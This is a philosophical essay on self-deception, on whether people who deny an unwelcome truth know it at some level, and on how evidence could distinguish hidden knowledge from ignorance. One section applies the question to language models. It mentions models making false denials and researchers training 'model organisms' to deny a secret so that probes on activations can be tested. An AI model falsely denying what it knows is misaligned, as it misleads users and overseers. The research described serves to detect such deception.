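# Hidden knowledge or no knowledge: self-deception, ignorance and the evidence that could tell them apart

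## How can the same denial come from knowledge or from ignorance?

Philosophers agree on little about self-deception except that it involves forming or keeping a false belief, or seeming to, because of a motive such as a desire or emotion and against the evidence one has. The minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception* (2006) includes this and adds that the person may also behave as if partly aware of the truth. If self-deceivers really are aware of the truth, they know something that they deny. Otherwise their condition looks a lot like ignorance combined with a wish, and it isn't obvious what anyone could observe that would tell the two apart. AI researchers now face a version of the same problem with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can also produce false denials.

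The same entry describes a student called Ellen, who says her biology class is going well. She never looks at her quiz and test results, and says she doesn't need to because she knows she got everything right. When her teacher tries to catch her after class to talk about her poor grades, she hurries away. She also ignores an email from the teacher with the subject line "your class performance". She feels a flash of dread at the thought of facing any of this, though outwardly she is calm and confident. Some philosophers conclude that Ellen knows how badly she is doing, while others reply that a mere suspicion would produce the same behaviour.

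That disagreement depends on what a few everyday words mean. Ellen's statement is a denial because she rejects something true, whether or not she is sincere. To believe something is to take it as true. Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, argues that the risks people accept are the best guide to what they believe, so someone who tastes a food gives better evidence of thinking it safe than someone who only calls it safe. Belief also comes in degrees, from barely convinced to certain. Knowledge is, roughly, true belief that rests on good grounds rather than luck. Ellen could know that she is failing without opening any of her results if she remembers how many questions she left blank.

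Suspicion is weaker than belief. Ellen suspects that she is failing if she takes it to be a real possibility without believing it. A person can believe one thing and suspect the opposite. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-deception* (1998) points out that there is nothing odd about thinking "I believe that p, but I may be mistaken". Ignorance is not having the truth at all, because the person either never received the information or didn't understand it.

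### Four explanations of what Ellen says

Ellen may be lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Whether someone is lying therefore depends on what they believe, so a person who repeats a falsehood in good faith is not lying. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies when he tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in a place where he believes the comrade is not, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

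If Ellen is lying, she consciously believes that she is doing badly, and her behaviour should depend on who is watching. She has to pretend in front of her classmates and parents, but she has much less reason to pretend when she is alone with her laptop. There, one would expect her to open the teacher's email, if only to find out how much time she has left, and perhaps to look up the last date for dropping the class. Lying explains well why she runs from the teacher in a crowded corridor, but it is a weaker explanation for why she leaves the email unread, although liars can dread bad news too.

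Or Ellen may be sincere and yet know the truth unconsciously. This is the dual-belief view, on which a self-deceiver believes both the welcome falsehood and the unwelcome truth. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, explains the reasoning behind hidden-belief views through the case of a woman whose business is failing and who insists that things are picking up. The argument is that she wouldn't know to avoid her accountant unless some part of her already believed what the accountant would tell her. If Ellen is like this, her avoidance should continue when nobody is watching, and it should be selective, so that she opens the teacher's message about lab times but skips the one about her performance. When she stands to lose something by being wrong, she should tend to act on the truth. For example, she might decline to put down a deposit for a summer biology programme and give an unrelated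 reason, which she herself accepts.

A third possibility is that Ellen's belief is false and motivated, and that she never knew better. The philosopher Alfred Mele has developed this deflationary view in the most detail. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, describes how a wish can bias the way people handle evidence. They explain away unwelcome data, read it as good news, dwell on the pleasant part of it, or search only where good news is likely. One of Mele's characters, Rex, receives a rejection from a journal and decides that the referees misunderstood two complex points. A few days later, Rex rereads the comments more calmly and sees that the referees were right. Rex had not believed this before then, so there was no such belief to hide.

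An Ellen of this kind might glance at a poor quiz result and blame the wording of the questions. She should also be willing to bet on her belief, as Van Leeuwen's businesswoman does when she takes out a loan because she expects profits that never come. But this explanation accounts for Ellen running away from the teacher only if she also suspects that her belief is false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which Edna believes, against strong evidence, that her husband is faithful. If she turns cool towards him and keeps asking where he has been, she may only suspect an affair. If Ellen has a suspicion and a strong wish, she too will feel dread and leave the email unopened, much as she would if she knew.

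Finally, Ellen may just be ignorant. Perhaps the quizzes seemed easy because she didn't see what the questions required. This is common enough to take seriously, and there is evidence of it in her own subject. In one study from *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course*, 310 students estimated their exam scores over a semester. On the first exam they guessed too high on average, and the weakest students were furthest off. Their estimates improved with each exam, and by the final they were guessing too low. This is roughly what we would expect if many of them had lacked information at the start and then got it.

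If Ellen were ignorant, she would have no reason to treat her biology teacher differently from any other teacher. She might not have looked at her marks, but for an ordinary reason, such as forgetting her password. She would stop to talk after class and open the email, and its contents would surprise her. The full story is therefore strong evidence against plain ignorance, but nearly all of that evidence comes from what she does. Someone who only heard her say "it's going well" would have no grounds for ruling ignorance out.

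### Two questions that are easy to run together

The lying Ellen and the unconsciously knowing Ellen both represent the truth in some form that could guide what they do, and both have a motive that explains why they don't state it. Only the lying Ellen is aware of what she knows. The Ellen with a motivated false belief also has a motive, but she has at most a suspicion of the truth. The ignorant Ellen doesn't represent the truth, and no motive explains why she doesn't state it.

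In the remaining combination, a person has the knowledge and no motive to hide it. They may know how to do something but be unable to put it into words, which philosophers and psychologists call tacit knowledge. A person can therefore fail to state the truth despite knowing it, without deceiving themselves or anyone else.

Ellen took the quizzes, so her memory may hold everything she needs to work out that she is failing. But having the evidence for a conclusion is different from having drawn it. On Mele's account, as Van Leeuwen explains it, self-deceivers may have data that should convince them of the truth without believing it at any level.

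Evidence about people's motives doesn't settle whether they have the truth somewhere in mind. In three studies of real courses, Serra and DeMarree found that the grades students wanted strongly biased the grades they predicted, even when they predicted them straight after the exam (*Unskilled and unaware in the classroom*, 2016). This is good evidence that wishes shape what students say about their performance, but it is no evidence that the same students privately held a more accurate estimate.

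Roy-Chowdhury's *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss* offers a hint in the other direction. It compared teenagers' memories of their mathematics report cards with the official records. The teenagers made more errors in recalling low grades, and their memories were more flattering when the survey came later. Their confidence in their own ability followed the grades they remembered, not the grades they had received. If they had still known the true grades without being aware of it, and that knowledge still affected them, one might have expected it to lower their confidence. It seems more likely that their memory of the true grades had faded, though the survey recorded only what they said about their confidence, which may differ from what they felt.

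### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

The likelihood ratio gives a way to compare clues. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the subject knows the truth, divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the subject doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) states the rule for using it:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

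The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student who knows she is failing would flatly deny it 95% of the time, and that a student who has no idea she is failing would deny it just as often. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so Ellen's denial should not change the odds one gives that she knows she is failing.

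The same problem arose in the trial of Sally Clark, whom a British jury convicted of murdering her two infant sons. The jury had heard how rarely two such deaths occur naturally in one family. But both boys would be dead whether she had killed them or they had died of natural causes, so the two deaths alone have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the more probable explanation is whichever was more probable beforehand. An appeal court later overturned the conviction.

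Suppose that Ellen's pattern of conduct, including the unread email, the hurried exits and the dread, is 60% likely if she knows and 3% likely if she is ignorant. The pattern is then 60/3 = 20 times as likely if she knows. If knowledge and ignorance seemed equally likely at first, the odds are now 20 to 1 that she knows, a probability of about 95%.

A ratio of 20 means about 95% only if the odds started out even. If they had started at 1 to 99, they would now be 20 to 99, which is only about 17%. The entry on legal probabilism works through a blood-match example with the same proportions. A 5% chance that an innocent person would match by coincidence does not make it 95% probable that the defendant left the blood. Lawyers call this mistaken inference the prosecutor's fallacy.

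A ratio also depends on which two hypotheses it compares. Ellen's ratio of 20 compares knowledge with plain ignorance. Suppose that she would show the same pattern 50% of the time if she merely suspected the truth. The ratio of knowledge to suspicion is then 60/50, or 1.2, so strong evidence against plain ignorance is almost no evidence against suspicion. Combining all the students who don't know into one group doesn't solve the problem. If nine in ten of them are plainly ignorant and one in ten is suspicious, the pattern has a probability of 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7% in the group, and the ratio falls from 20 to just under 8.

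Combining clues helps less than it seems to. If the unread email and the hurried exit each had a ratio of 20, we could multiply the ratios to get 400 only if the clues were independent, meaning that, given what Ellen does or doesn't know, seeing one doesn't change the probability of the other. They probably aren't independent, because a student who was frightened of this teacher for some other reason would also leave the email unread and hurry out. A paediatrician at Clark's trial made this kind of mistake by squaring a 1 in 8,543 chance of a single natural death to get 1 in 73 million for two. Shared genes or a shared home could make a second death in the same family much more likely.

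Real figures for behaviour like Ellen's are less dramatic than the invented ones. Christiansen, Calvert and Morris (2024), in *Factors Affecting Students’ Likelihood to Access Feedback*, analysed almost 300,000 assignments at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. Students left the marked work uncollected for 25% of assignments in the lowest score band and 6% in the highest. Uncollected work therefore favours "this student did badly" over "this student did well" by a ratio of about 4. But the ratio doesn't compare students who knew their score with students who didn't, since the online system let students see their score without downloading the feedback.

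Rury (2023) asked students in an introductory economics class what they would pay to learn, or to avoid learning, their rank on a midterm. One in ten would pay to avoid learning it, but students' beliefs about their own performance did not predict who wanted the information. In that class, avoiding the news was therefore poor evidence that a student expected it to be bad.

### Terms for language models

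Researchers study similar questions in language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Training adjusts the numbers that define this function, first so that it predicts existing text well and then, usually, so that its answers score highly with human or automatic graders. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is false. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model deliberately trained to have a known trait, such as a secret that it denies, so that researchers can test whether their methods find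 it. Researchers often grade a detection method by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive case (say, a false denial) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases overall, so it is not a likelihood ratio, which requires choosing a cut-off score. If a probe flags 60% of false denials and 3% of honest ones at that cut-off, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 20.

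## Does a self-deceiver know the truth at some level?

The philosopher Amélie Rorty invented a cancer specialist, Dr Androvna, who believes that she doesn't have cancer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, she also draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that suggest she expects to be gone soon. Suppose that she does have cancer, with symptoms she would recognise at once in a patient. Philosophers who agree about everything she does still disagree about whether she knows she has it, and much of their disagreement comes from the word "deceive".

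### Two paradoxes from one comparison

In an ordinary successful lie, one person believes that a statement (p) is false and deliberately gets someone else to believe it. If self-deception works the same way, Androvna has to believe that she has cancer (not-p) and deliberately get herself to believe that she doesn't (p).

The static paradox concerns Androvna's state of mind. As the deceiver she believes not-p, and as the victim she believes p, so she must believe both at once. Baghramian and Nicholson distinguish two descriptions of this in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*. The claim that she believes p and doesn't believe p is a contradiction, so it can't be true. The claim that she believes p and also believes not-p is consistent, though the two beliefs can't both be true. Holding both is peculiar but may be possible, especially if she never combines them into the single thought that she both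 has and doesn't have cancer.

The dynamic paradox concerns how a person becomes self-deceived. To deceive herself on purpose, she would have to know what she was doing, but that knowledge would keep the deception from working, just as someone who has palmed a card can't sincerely wonder where it went.

A few philosophers, including Mary Haight and David Kipp, accept these arguments and conclude that nobody really deceives themselves. Most think self-deception is too common to deny. The comparison with lying is also hard to give up, because it explains how self-deception differs from an honest mistake and why people hold self-deceivers responsible.

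Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, attacks the comparison itself. Mele once told his son that some keys were on a desk, mistakenly believing that they were. In one dictionary sense he deceived his son, because he caused him to believe something false, but he did so unintentionally and without knowing the truth. If someone can deceive without knowing the truth, then "Androvna deceived herself" doesn't imply that she ever knew she was ill. It doesn't imply that she was ignorant either. The definition can't tell us whether she knew, so we have to ask which account best explains how people like her behave.

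### Separating the deceiver from the deceived

Philosophers who want to keep the comparison need some way to separate the deceiver from the victim. One way is to separate them in time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official who has broken the law destroys the records and plants false diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten, and her forgeries convince her that she is innocent. Roy Sorensen treats self-deception as an event spread over time in this way. José Luis Bermúdez adds that people can lose touch with an intention while they are still carrying it out.

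Neither paradox affects the official, because she never holds the two beliefs together and is no longer aware of the trick by the time it works. But this also means that she no longer knows the truth when she denies it at the inquiry. She is as sincere and as uninformed as a colleague who had nothing to do with the crime. Robert Audi, in a commentary on Mele's article, calls a similar case "self-caused deception" and doesn't count it as self-deception. Androvna's case is different because she writes her letters during the period when she thinks she is well.

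The alternative is to divide the mind at a single time, and Donald Davidson's version is the most modest. As Baghramian and Nicholson set it out, it has three steps. First, Androvna has evidence that leads her to believe she probably has cancer. Second, this thought motivates her to make herself believe the opposite, and she intentionally acts to bring that about. Third, the unwelcome thought has to persist, because it sustains the false belief. Davidson therefore needs her to have both, and he posits a boundary in her mind that keeps them apart. The rule that one should believe whatever one's total evidence best supports also ends up on the far side of the boundary, so it doesn't affect what she concludes about her health.

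David Pears treats the deceiving part as a separate centre of agency, and Rorty treats it as a fairly independent agent with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. John King-Farlow compared a person to "a large, loose sort of committee" whose members deceive one another.

The stronger versions are hard to accept because the deceiving part would need so many abilities. According to Van Leeuwen, it would need the goal of deceiving, the belief that its message is false, a way of passing information to the rest of the mind, and knowledge of what the rest of the mind already knows. A part with all of these would be nearly a whole person. Mark Johnston complained that even Davidson's account, taken literally, makes the self-deceiver the victim of something like multiple personality. Sissela Bok saw a regress, because if the smaller selves can deceive themselves too, they will need still smaller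 selves inside them.

Davidson could reply that his boundary divides the mind without creating a second agent, but William Talbott's objection still applies to him. Talbott argues that these accounts add a division that we don't need to explain the rest of mental life, and that philosophers have invented it to escape the paradox.

Bermúdez answers that we need some division anyway. People can't check every belief against every other because a search through memory only goes so far, so a person can hold two contradictory beliefs without ever comparing them. Someone can know that a shop closes on Mondays and still set off for it on a Monday. This makes it easy to accept that people hold contradictory beliefs, but I doubt that anyone should use the shopper as a model for Androvna. The shopper sees the mistake as soon as a friend mentions what day it is, whereas a self-deceiver typically holds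 out when friends raise the subject. A limited memory search doesn't explain that. Something has to keep the painful belief separate because it is painful, and critics say this part is made up for the purpose.

Mele challenged his critics to produce convincing evidence of a self-deceiver with dual beliefs, though he never claimed that such beliefs were impossible. He concluded from their replies that none had done so. In the best-known attempt, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim took bodily responses as the sign of a hidden belief, which Mele disputes. Neil Levy later proposed anosognosia as an example, which Porcher discusses in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* Patients with this condition seem to believe that nothing is wrong with them despite a serious impairment such as a paralysed arm. Even if some of these patients do have both beliefs, their neurological condition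 may not show much about self-deception in someone like the doctor who writes sad letters.

### What Mele puts in place of a hidden belief

Mele published four conditions in the 1990s and added two more in 2012. He offers them as jointly sufficient, meaning that anyone who meets all six has entered self-deception in acquiring a belief that p. In Mele's final version, slightly simplified, they are:

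1. The belief that p is false.
2. The person treats data that are relevant to p, or that seem to be, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a "nondeviant" way.
4. The data that the person has at the time support not-p better than p.
5. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance that not-p.
6. The person reaches the belief through reflective, critical reasoning, and is wrong to think that this reasoning was properly directed.

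An example from Audi shows why the word "nondeviant" is needed. Someone who hopes that a plane crashed because of a mechanical failure looks for people who think so. While looking, he happens to meet a woman who persuades him that it was a bomb, when it was in fact a mechanical failure. His bias has led him to a false belief, but he hasn't deceived himself. Mele rules the case out because the bias produced the belief by an abnormal route, though he admits that it is hard to say exactly which routes are normal.

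The sixth condition deals with two other awkward cases. Dion Scott-Kakures describes a hungry cat that mistakes a noise for food falling into her bowl and runs towards it. Hunger may have biased the cat, but she did no reasoning about which she could be mistaken. Richard Holton describes a person who readily admits that she ignores certain data because they would undermine a belief she cherishes. Holton calls her wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived, because she makes no mistake about herself.

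None of the six conditions requires Androvna to believe that she has cancer. The fourth only concerns the data she has, and she may not have drawn the conclusion that they support. The fifth comes closest. Mele suggests that readers who think in degrees of belief should take "believes" to mean a confidence above 50%. Androvna could then be 70% confident that she is well, and so believe it, while giving cancer a 30% chance, which is significant. To believe both that she is well and that she has cancer, she would need more than 50% confidence in each, which would add up to more than 100%.

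An Androvna who meets the fifth condition still has the true and alarming conscious belief that she may well have cancer. She differs from someone who knows they have cancer largely in confidence, and that difference is much smaller than the one between knowing and never having suspected it.

But Mele doesn't think that every self-deceiver is like this. He would still count Rex, the author who blamed his referees, as self-deceived even if Rex had felt no doubt. He doesn't regard the fourth condition as necessary either. People who look only where good news is likely can end up with evidence that favours the falsehood. They neither know the truth nor have the evidence to work it out, and they differ from people who are simply uninformed only in how they searched.

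Davidson thought that a bias like this would make no sense unless the person was aware that the evidence pointed the other way, since nobody would have a reason to twist data that didn't look threatening. Mele answers by pointing first to biases without a motive. People tend to think that far more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letters. They have no stake in this, and they don't first work out the true figure and then avoid it. A wish can set off the same mechanisms, for example by making favourable data more vivid or by determining which hypothesis a person thinks of testing.

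Mele's main experimental support comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated, in its advanced stages, with breast cancer. They then rated on a six-point scale how convinced they were. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and considerably less convinced than the men. Among the men, the heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. When Kunda ran a study in which the reported hazards were modest, the heavy-consuming women were no more sceptical than the others.

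This is good evidence that a threat can bias belief. Mele adds that we needn't suppose the women first found the article convincing and then talked themselves out of it. The simpler explanation, that they didn't, seems more likely to me, but the study can't rule out that they did. It measured conviction by asking people how convinced they were, and that method would miss an unconscious belief.

### Why some wishes bias belief and others don't

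Bermúdez objects that Mele's account can't explain why self-deception is so selective. On that account, a desire and a few ordinary biases are enough to produce a false belief, yet plenty of people would love to have won the lottery and nearly all of them read their tickets correctly. Two people can also share a belief, want it to be true equally strongly and see the same evidence against it, yet only one of them changes their mind. Bermúdez thinks the one who holds out must also intend to bring about their own belief.

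Mele replies with a theory he takes from the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. People test everyday hypotheses, on this theory, in a way that guards against whichever mistake would be worst for them. For each hypothesis, a person has one level of confidence at which they will accept it and another at which they will reject it, and they stop looking when they reach either. The more they dread a particular false belief, the more confidence they need before they form it.

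The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain gourmet chocolate and would hate to learn that its maker exploits farmers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Josh needs to be only 60% confident to accept that the maker is innocent, but 95% confident to conclude that it is guilty. A reassuring sentence on the wrapper gets him to 65%, so he stops reading. If he worked for an organisation that campaigns for fair trade, he would lose his credibility if he were wrong. He would want the maker to be innocent just as much, but he would need 90% confidence before saying that it was, so he would keep reading and find the reports about the farms.

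Josh doesn't have to calculate any of this. On Mele's version of the theory, the relevant bad consequences are those it would be reasonable for him to expect if he thought about it, and his aversion to one mistake can steer his search automatically. In the first version of the story, he also doesn't know that the chocolate is tainted, because he stopped searching before he could find out.

The same theory covers what Mele calls "twisted" self-deception, in which someone believes something they want to be false. A jealous husband may convince himself on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, because he would find it worse to be made a fool of than to suspect her wrongly. Such cases are awkward for Bermúdez, who would have to explain why anyone would intend to believe something they want to be false.

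Bermúdez points out that people don't always deceive themselves, even when the costs of error favor it. Mele accepts this and says he never offered a complete list of causes. Jurjako raises the same problem for Bermúdez, asking why a wish leads to an intention in some cases and not in others. Bermúdez (2017), in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, replies that intentions can come from the way a person frames a situation, without any deliberation. A husband might see believing in his wife as an act of trust and loyalty, and form the intention because he wants to be that sort of man. This is plausible for some husbands. But Mele could use the same detail, since a man who sees the matter that way would presumably find it very costly to suspect a faithful wife.

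The dispute over selectivity bears less on hidden knowledge than one might expect. Bermúdez has in mind an intention to believe p whether or not p is true, and he says explicitly that the self-deceiver needn't have any belief about whether p is false. Even if he is right and self-deception is always intentional, it doesn't follow that even one self-deceiver knows the truth.

### The doctor's will

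The argument from tension bears on hidden knowledge much more directly. Audi says Mele leaves out the tension between what self-deceivers sincerely say and what, at some level, they know or truly believe. Eric Funkhouser places this tension between what they say and how they behave. For Kent Bach, the mark of a self-deceiver is that the truth is "dangerously close at hand" and keeps coming to mind, so the person has to keep pushing it away. Someone who had simply settled on a false belief wouldn't have to do that.

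Mele replies, as some philosophers do about Ellen, that a suspicion would be enough. I think this easily explains the will, since sensible people make wills when the risk is far below 30%. The letters are harder to explain. Most people don't say goodbye to everyone because of something they think probably won't happen, though a frightened person who worried about missing her last chance might. To favour hidden belief over suspicion, we would want her to do something that makes sense only if she is nearly sure, and nothing in the story as told is quite like that.

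Mele's critics think that some people's conduct is so at odds with their words that only a belief in the truth could explain it. Philosophers call these "deep-conflict" cases. Some critics add that Mele's own examples aren't self-deception. One example is Sid, a student who takes a classmate's refusals as playing hard to get. These critics think people like Sid are merely deluded, because they believe the falsehood single-mindedly.

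Lynch takes the opposite view, that people who know the truth and avoid thinking about it hardly seem deceived. For him, the paradigm of self-deception is someone who falsely believes something, against significant evidence, because they want it to be true. He describes such a person and sees no reason to think they secretly believed or even suspected the truth.

Part of this dispute is about what the term "self-deception" should cover. There could easily be some people who know the truth at some level and others who don't, and reserving the term for one group wouldn't tell us which group Androvna belongs to.

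### Knowing the truth without believing the falsehood

Audi keeps the hidden knowledge and avoids the static paradox by denying that the self-deceiver also believes the falsehood. On his account, Androvna unconsciously knows that she has cancer and doesn't believe that she is well. She only avows that she is well, meaning that she sincerely says so or is disposed to. Her unconscious knowledge easily explains the will and the letters.

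This account has more trouble explaining why self-deceivers often act on the falsehood as well as stating it, as Van Leeuwen's businesswoman does when she takes out her loan. If Androvna also signed a ten-year lease on a new clinic, a disposition to say "I'm fine" would hardly be enough to explain it.

Gendler (2007), in *Self-Deception as Pretense*, describes a state stronger than an avowal. On her account, self-deceivers pretend that the falsehood is true, in the sense in which people make believe or fantasise, often while believing the truth. The pretence plays most of the roles that a belief normally would. It seems vivid to them when they look inward, and it moves them to act in a wide range of circumstances, so it could get Androvna to sign the lease. Unlike a belief, a fantasy doesn't commit her to checking whether it is true, or to giving it up if it isn't.

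Baghramian and Nicholson worry that a state which feels like a belief and guides action like one may be very hard to tell apart from a belief. Gendler's claim is also narrower than her title suggests. In *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, Doggett quotes her as applying it to "the cleanest and most interesting cases". Wei (2020), in *The role of pretense in the process of self-deception*, argues that the account needs revision and that pretence plays a part in how people come to deceive themselves.

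For Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández, Androvna's false belief is about her own mind. She believes that she has cancer, which explains the will, but she also believes that she believes she is well, which explains what she tells people. These beliefs don't contradict each other, because only the first is about her health. On this view, she knows the truth about her health but is wrong about her own opinion of it, so asking her to search her conscience and say what she really thinks would be no use.

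Audi, Gendler, Funkhouser and Fernández all reject the dual-belief view's claim that a self-deceiver believes the falsehood, but they largely accept its claim that the self-deceiver also believes the truth. In the cases they have in mind, the person has a true belief that evidence might in principle reveal.

Eric Schwitzgebel questions whether we can always say even that much, because he thinks that people can be in between believing something and not believing it. One way to understand this is to think of a belief as a bundle of dispositions, such as to say certain things, to act in certain ways and to feel surprise at certain news. Most people who believe they have cancer have nearly all of these dispositions, but Androvna has only some of them, along with some of the dispositions of a person who believes she is well. There may then be no definite answer to whether she believes she has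 cancer, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In later work, Funkhouser also concluded that what a person believes is indeterminate in cases of deep conflict.

Chan and Rowbottom make a different but easily confused suggestion, that a self-deceiver's confidence goes up and down. In their example, a husband's belief in his wife's fidelity falls sharply when he finds threatening evidence. His despair then makes him dwell on signs of her love, and his confidence climbs back higher than the evidence justifies. If Androvna is like him, she might be almost sure that she is dying on the night she writes her letters and fairly sure that she is well the next morning. There would be a definite answer to what she believed at each moment, but the letters would be poor evidence of what she believed when she denied being ill at breakfast.

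### How each kind of self-deceiver differs from someone who is ignorant

*The irrational project* (Griffioen, 2010) describes another doctor in denial, Parker, a neurologist and an expert on Parkinson's disease. He has hand tremors, he stumbles over nothing, he has started to shuffle his feet, and the disease runs in his family. He says he is under a lot of stress at work. He may only be ignorant, because he hasn't noticed the symptoms or has failed to see what they indicate. Griffioen calls this kind of failure unmotivated and says it may be fairly easy to correct. A colleague could go through the evidence with him, and he would book a test.

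If Parker has a hidden belief in the truth, he differs from his ignorant double in what he knows now. It wouldn't matter how he came to be that way. Audi accepts this consequence and says that a perfect replica of a self-deceived person would be self-deceived too, from the moment of its creation.

For Mele, self-deception is a false belief with a particular kind of history. The replica would not qualify, because it hasn't had time to treat any data in a biased way. Two Parkers could have the same symptoms and hold the same false belief with equal confidence, but one might have reached it because he dreaded the disease and the other because he had just read a good book about stress. Only the first has deceived himself, and a complete description of their current beliefs might not reveal which one he is. It would be more useful to find out whether each man diagnoses the same symptoms correctly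 in a stranger, or sees his own case differently once he has less at stake. If a search found no hidden belief in one of them, Mele would not conclude from this that he was merely ignorant.

If someone is in between believing and not believing, there may be no definite fact about which they do. We could learn everything Androvna is disposed to say, do and feel about her illness, and the question of whether she believes she has it would still have no yes-or-no answer.

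## Can someone know something without being aware of it?

Audi thinks that Dr Androvna unconsciously knows she has cancer. This can be true only if people can know things without being aware of them. Self-deception is poor evidence for this, because philosophers disagree about what self-deceivers know. Cases in which nobody has anything to hide are easier to judge.

### Faces, bicycles and forgotten dates

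Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say which features they go by. Polanyi also used the example of a cyclist, who steers to the left when she starts to fall to the left, and how sharply she needs to turn depends on her speed and how far she is leaning. Few cyclists could state this rule, and a beginner who learned it from a book would still fall off.

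But cyclists know that they can ride, and someone who spots Anna in a crowd can say "there's Anna", even though they can't explain how they do it. Polanyi also cited an experiment by Eriksen and Kuethe that comes closer to showing that someone can know a fact without being aware of it. They gave people an electric shock whenever they said something associated with certain words. The people learned to avoid those associations, but when questioned they didn't seem to know that they were avoiding anything. How much this proves depends on whether the questions would have brought out everything they had noticed.

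In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a case that Ambardekar discusses in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Tom quizzes a French Canadian called Jean on English history, and Jean sincerely says he doesn't know any. He needs prompting and thinks he is guessing, but he gets too many answers right for luck to be a good explanation. He once learned some of the dates and has forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean knows these answers without believing them. If Radford is right, the usual definition is wrong to treat knowledge as a kind of belief.

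Later philosophers have mostly argued about Kate, a student whose case Rose and Schaffer (2012) set out in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*. The last question on Kate's history test is about the year Queen Elizabeth died. She has memorised the answer and is relieved to see the question. Then the teacher announces that only a minute is left, and Kate panics. Her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", feeling that she is only guessing.

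In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) argue that Kate knows the date but doesn't fully believe it, and present survey evidence that many people share this intuition. Another of their five cases is a husband who knows that his wife is cheating on him but can't fully believe it. They link knowledge to capacity and belief to tendency. Kate has the capacity to get the date right, but while she is panicking she has little tendency to think or act as if 1603 were the right date.

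Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate does believe it, because the date is stored in her memory and panic only keeps her from using it. When they made clear to survey participants that they meant belief in this stored sense, people tended to agree that she believed it. The two sides disagree mainly about what "belief" means, since both accept that Kate has the information and that her lack of confidence doesn't take it away.

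Jean goes further than Kate by saying outright that he doesn't know any history. His denial is sincere, but his answers show that it is false. Unlike a typical self-deceiver, though, neither Jean nor Kate resists the truth. Kate writes down the right date, and Jean answers as soon as Tom presses him.

### Information that nobody knows

A woman who had measles as a baby may still have antibodies to it. They carry information about her past, but that doesn't mean she knows she had measles. If every trace of a fact inside a person counted as knowledge, people would have hidden knowledge of much of what had happened to them.

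Brains contain similar traces. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, uses the word "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. In one of his examples, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a woman, identical except that one had been retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they couldn't say why, and most couldn't point to any difference between the two. Something in them had registered the size of the pupils, but Stich thinks it would be odd to say they believed the pupils were larger.

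He gives two reasons. The first is that people normally have access to what they believe, so a cooperative adult will generally tell you what she believes if you ask. The second is that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. A man who believes that the retouched photograph has larger pupils and larger earlobes can conclude that someone has enlarged several features. One of Hess's men who had noticed only the earlobes wouldn't draw that conclusion, even though his brain had also registered the pupils.

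Grammar is Stich's other main example. English speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, presumably because they store some information about the rules. Suppose you store a certain rule, and a linguist convinces you that if English has that rule, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although you would if you believed that English has the rule.

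Some of Hess's men might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them. Stich thinks the question would have given them a new belief rather than revealed an existing one. Anyone who questions a self-deceiver faces the same uncertainty. If a friend gets Ellen, the failing biology student, to count the questions she left blank, and she admits that she must be failing, she may have known it all along or only just worked it out.

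Access and inference usually go together, but one can occur without the other. Smithies, in a later piece also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who can consciously judge that a grammatical principle is true but isn't disposed to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. A self-deceiver with a hidden belief would instead reason from the truth without having conscious access to it.

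Gareth Evans and Martin Davies defended the idea that speakers have tacit knowledge of the rules of their language against sceptics, who had asked what it could mean to tacitly know one set of rules when a different set would allow exactly the same sentences. Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have memorised the meanings of all hundred sentences, while another had learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both would understand every sentence, but if the second speaker lost one name after a stroke, she would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first could lose a single sentence. Davies refined the idea by requiring the pattern of causes inside the speaker to match the steps for deriving each sentence's meaning from the rules.

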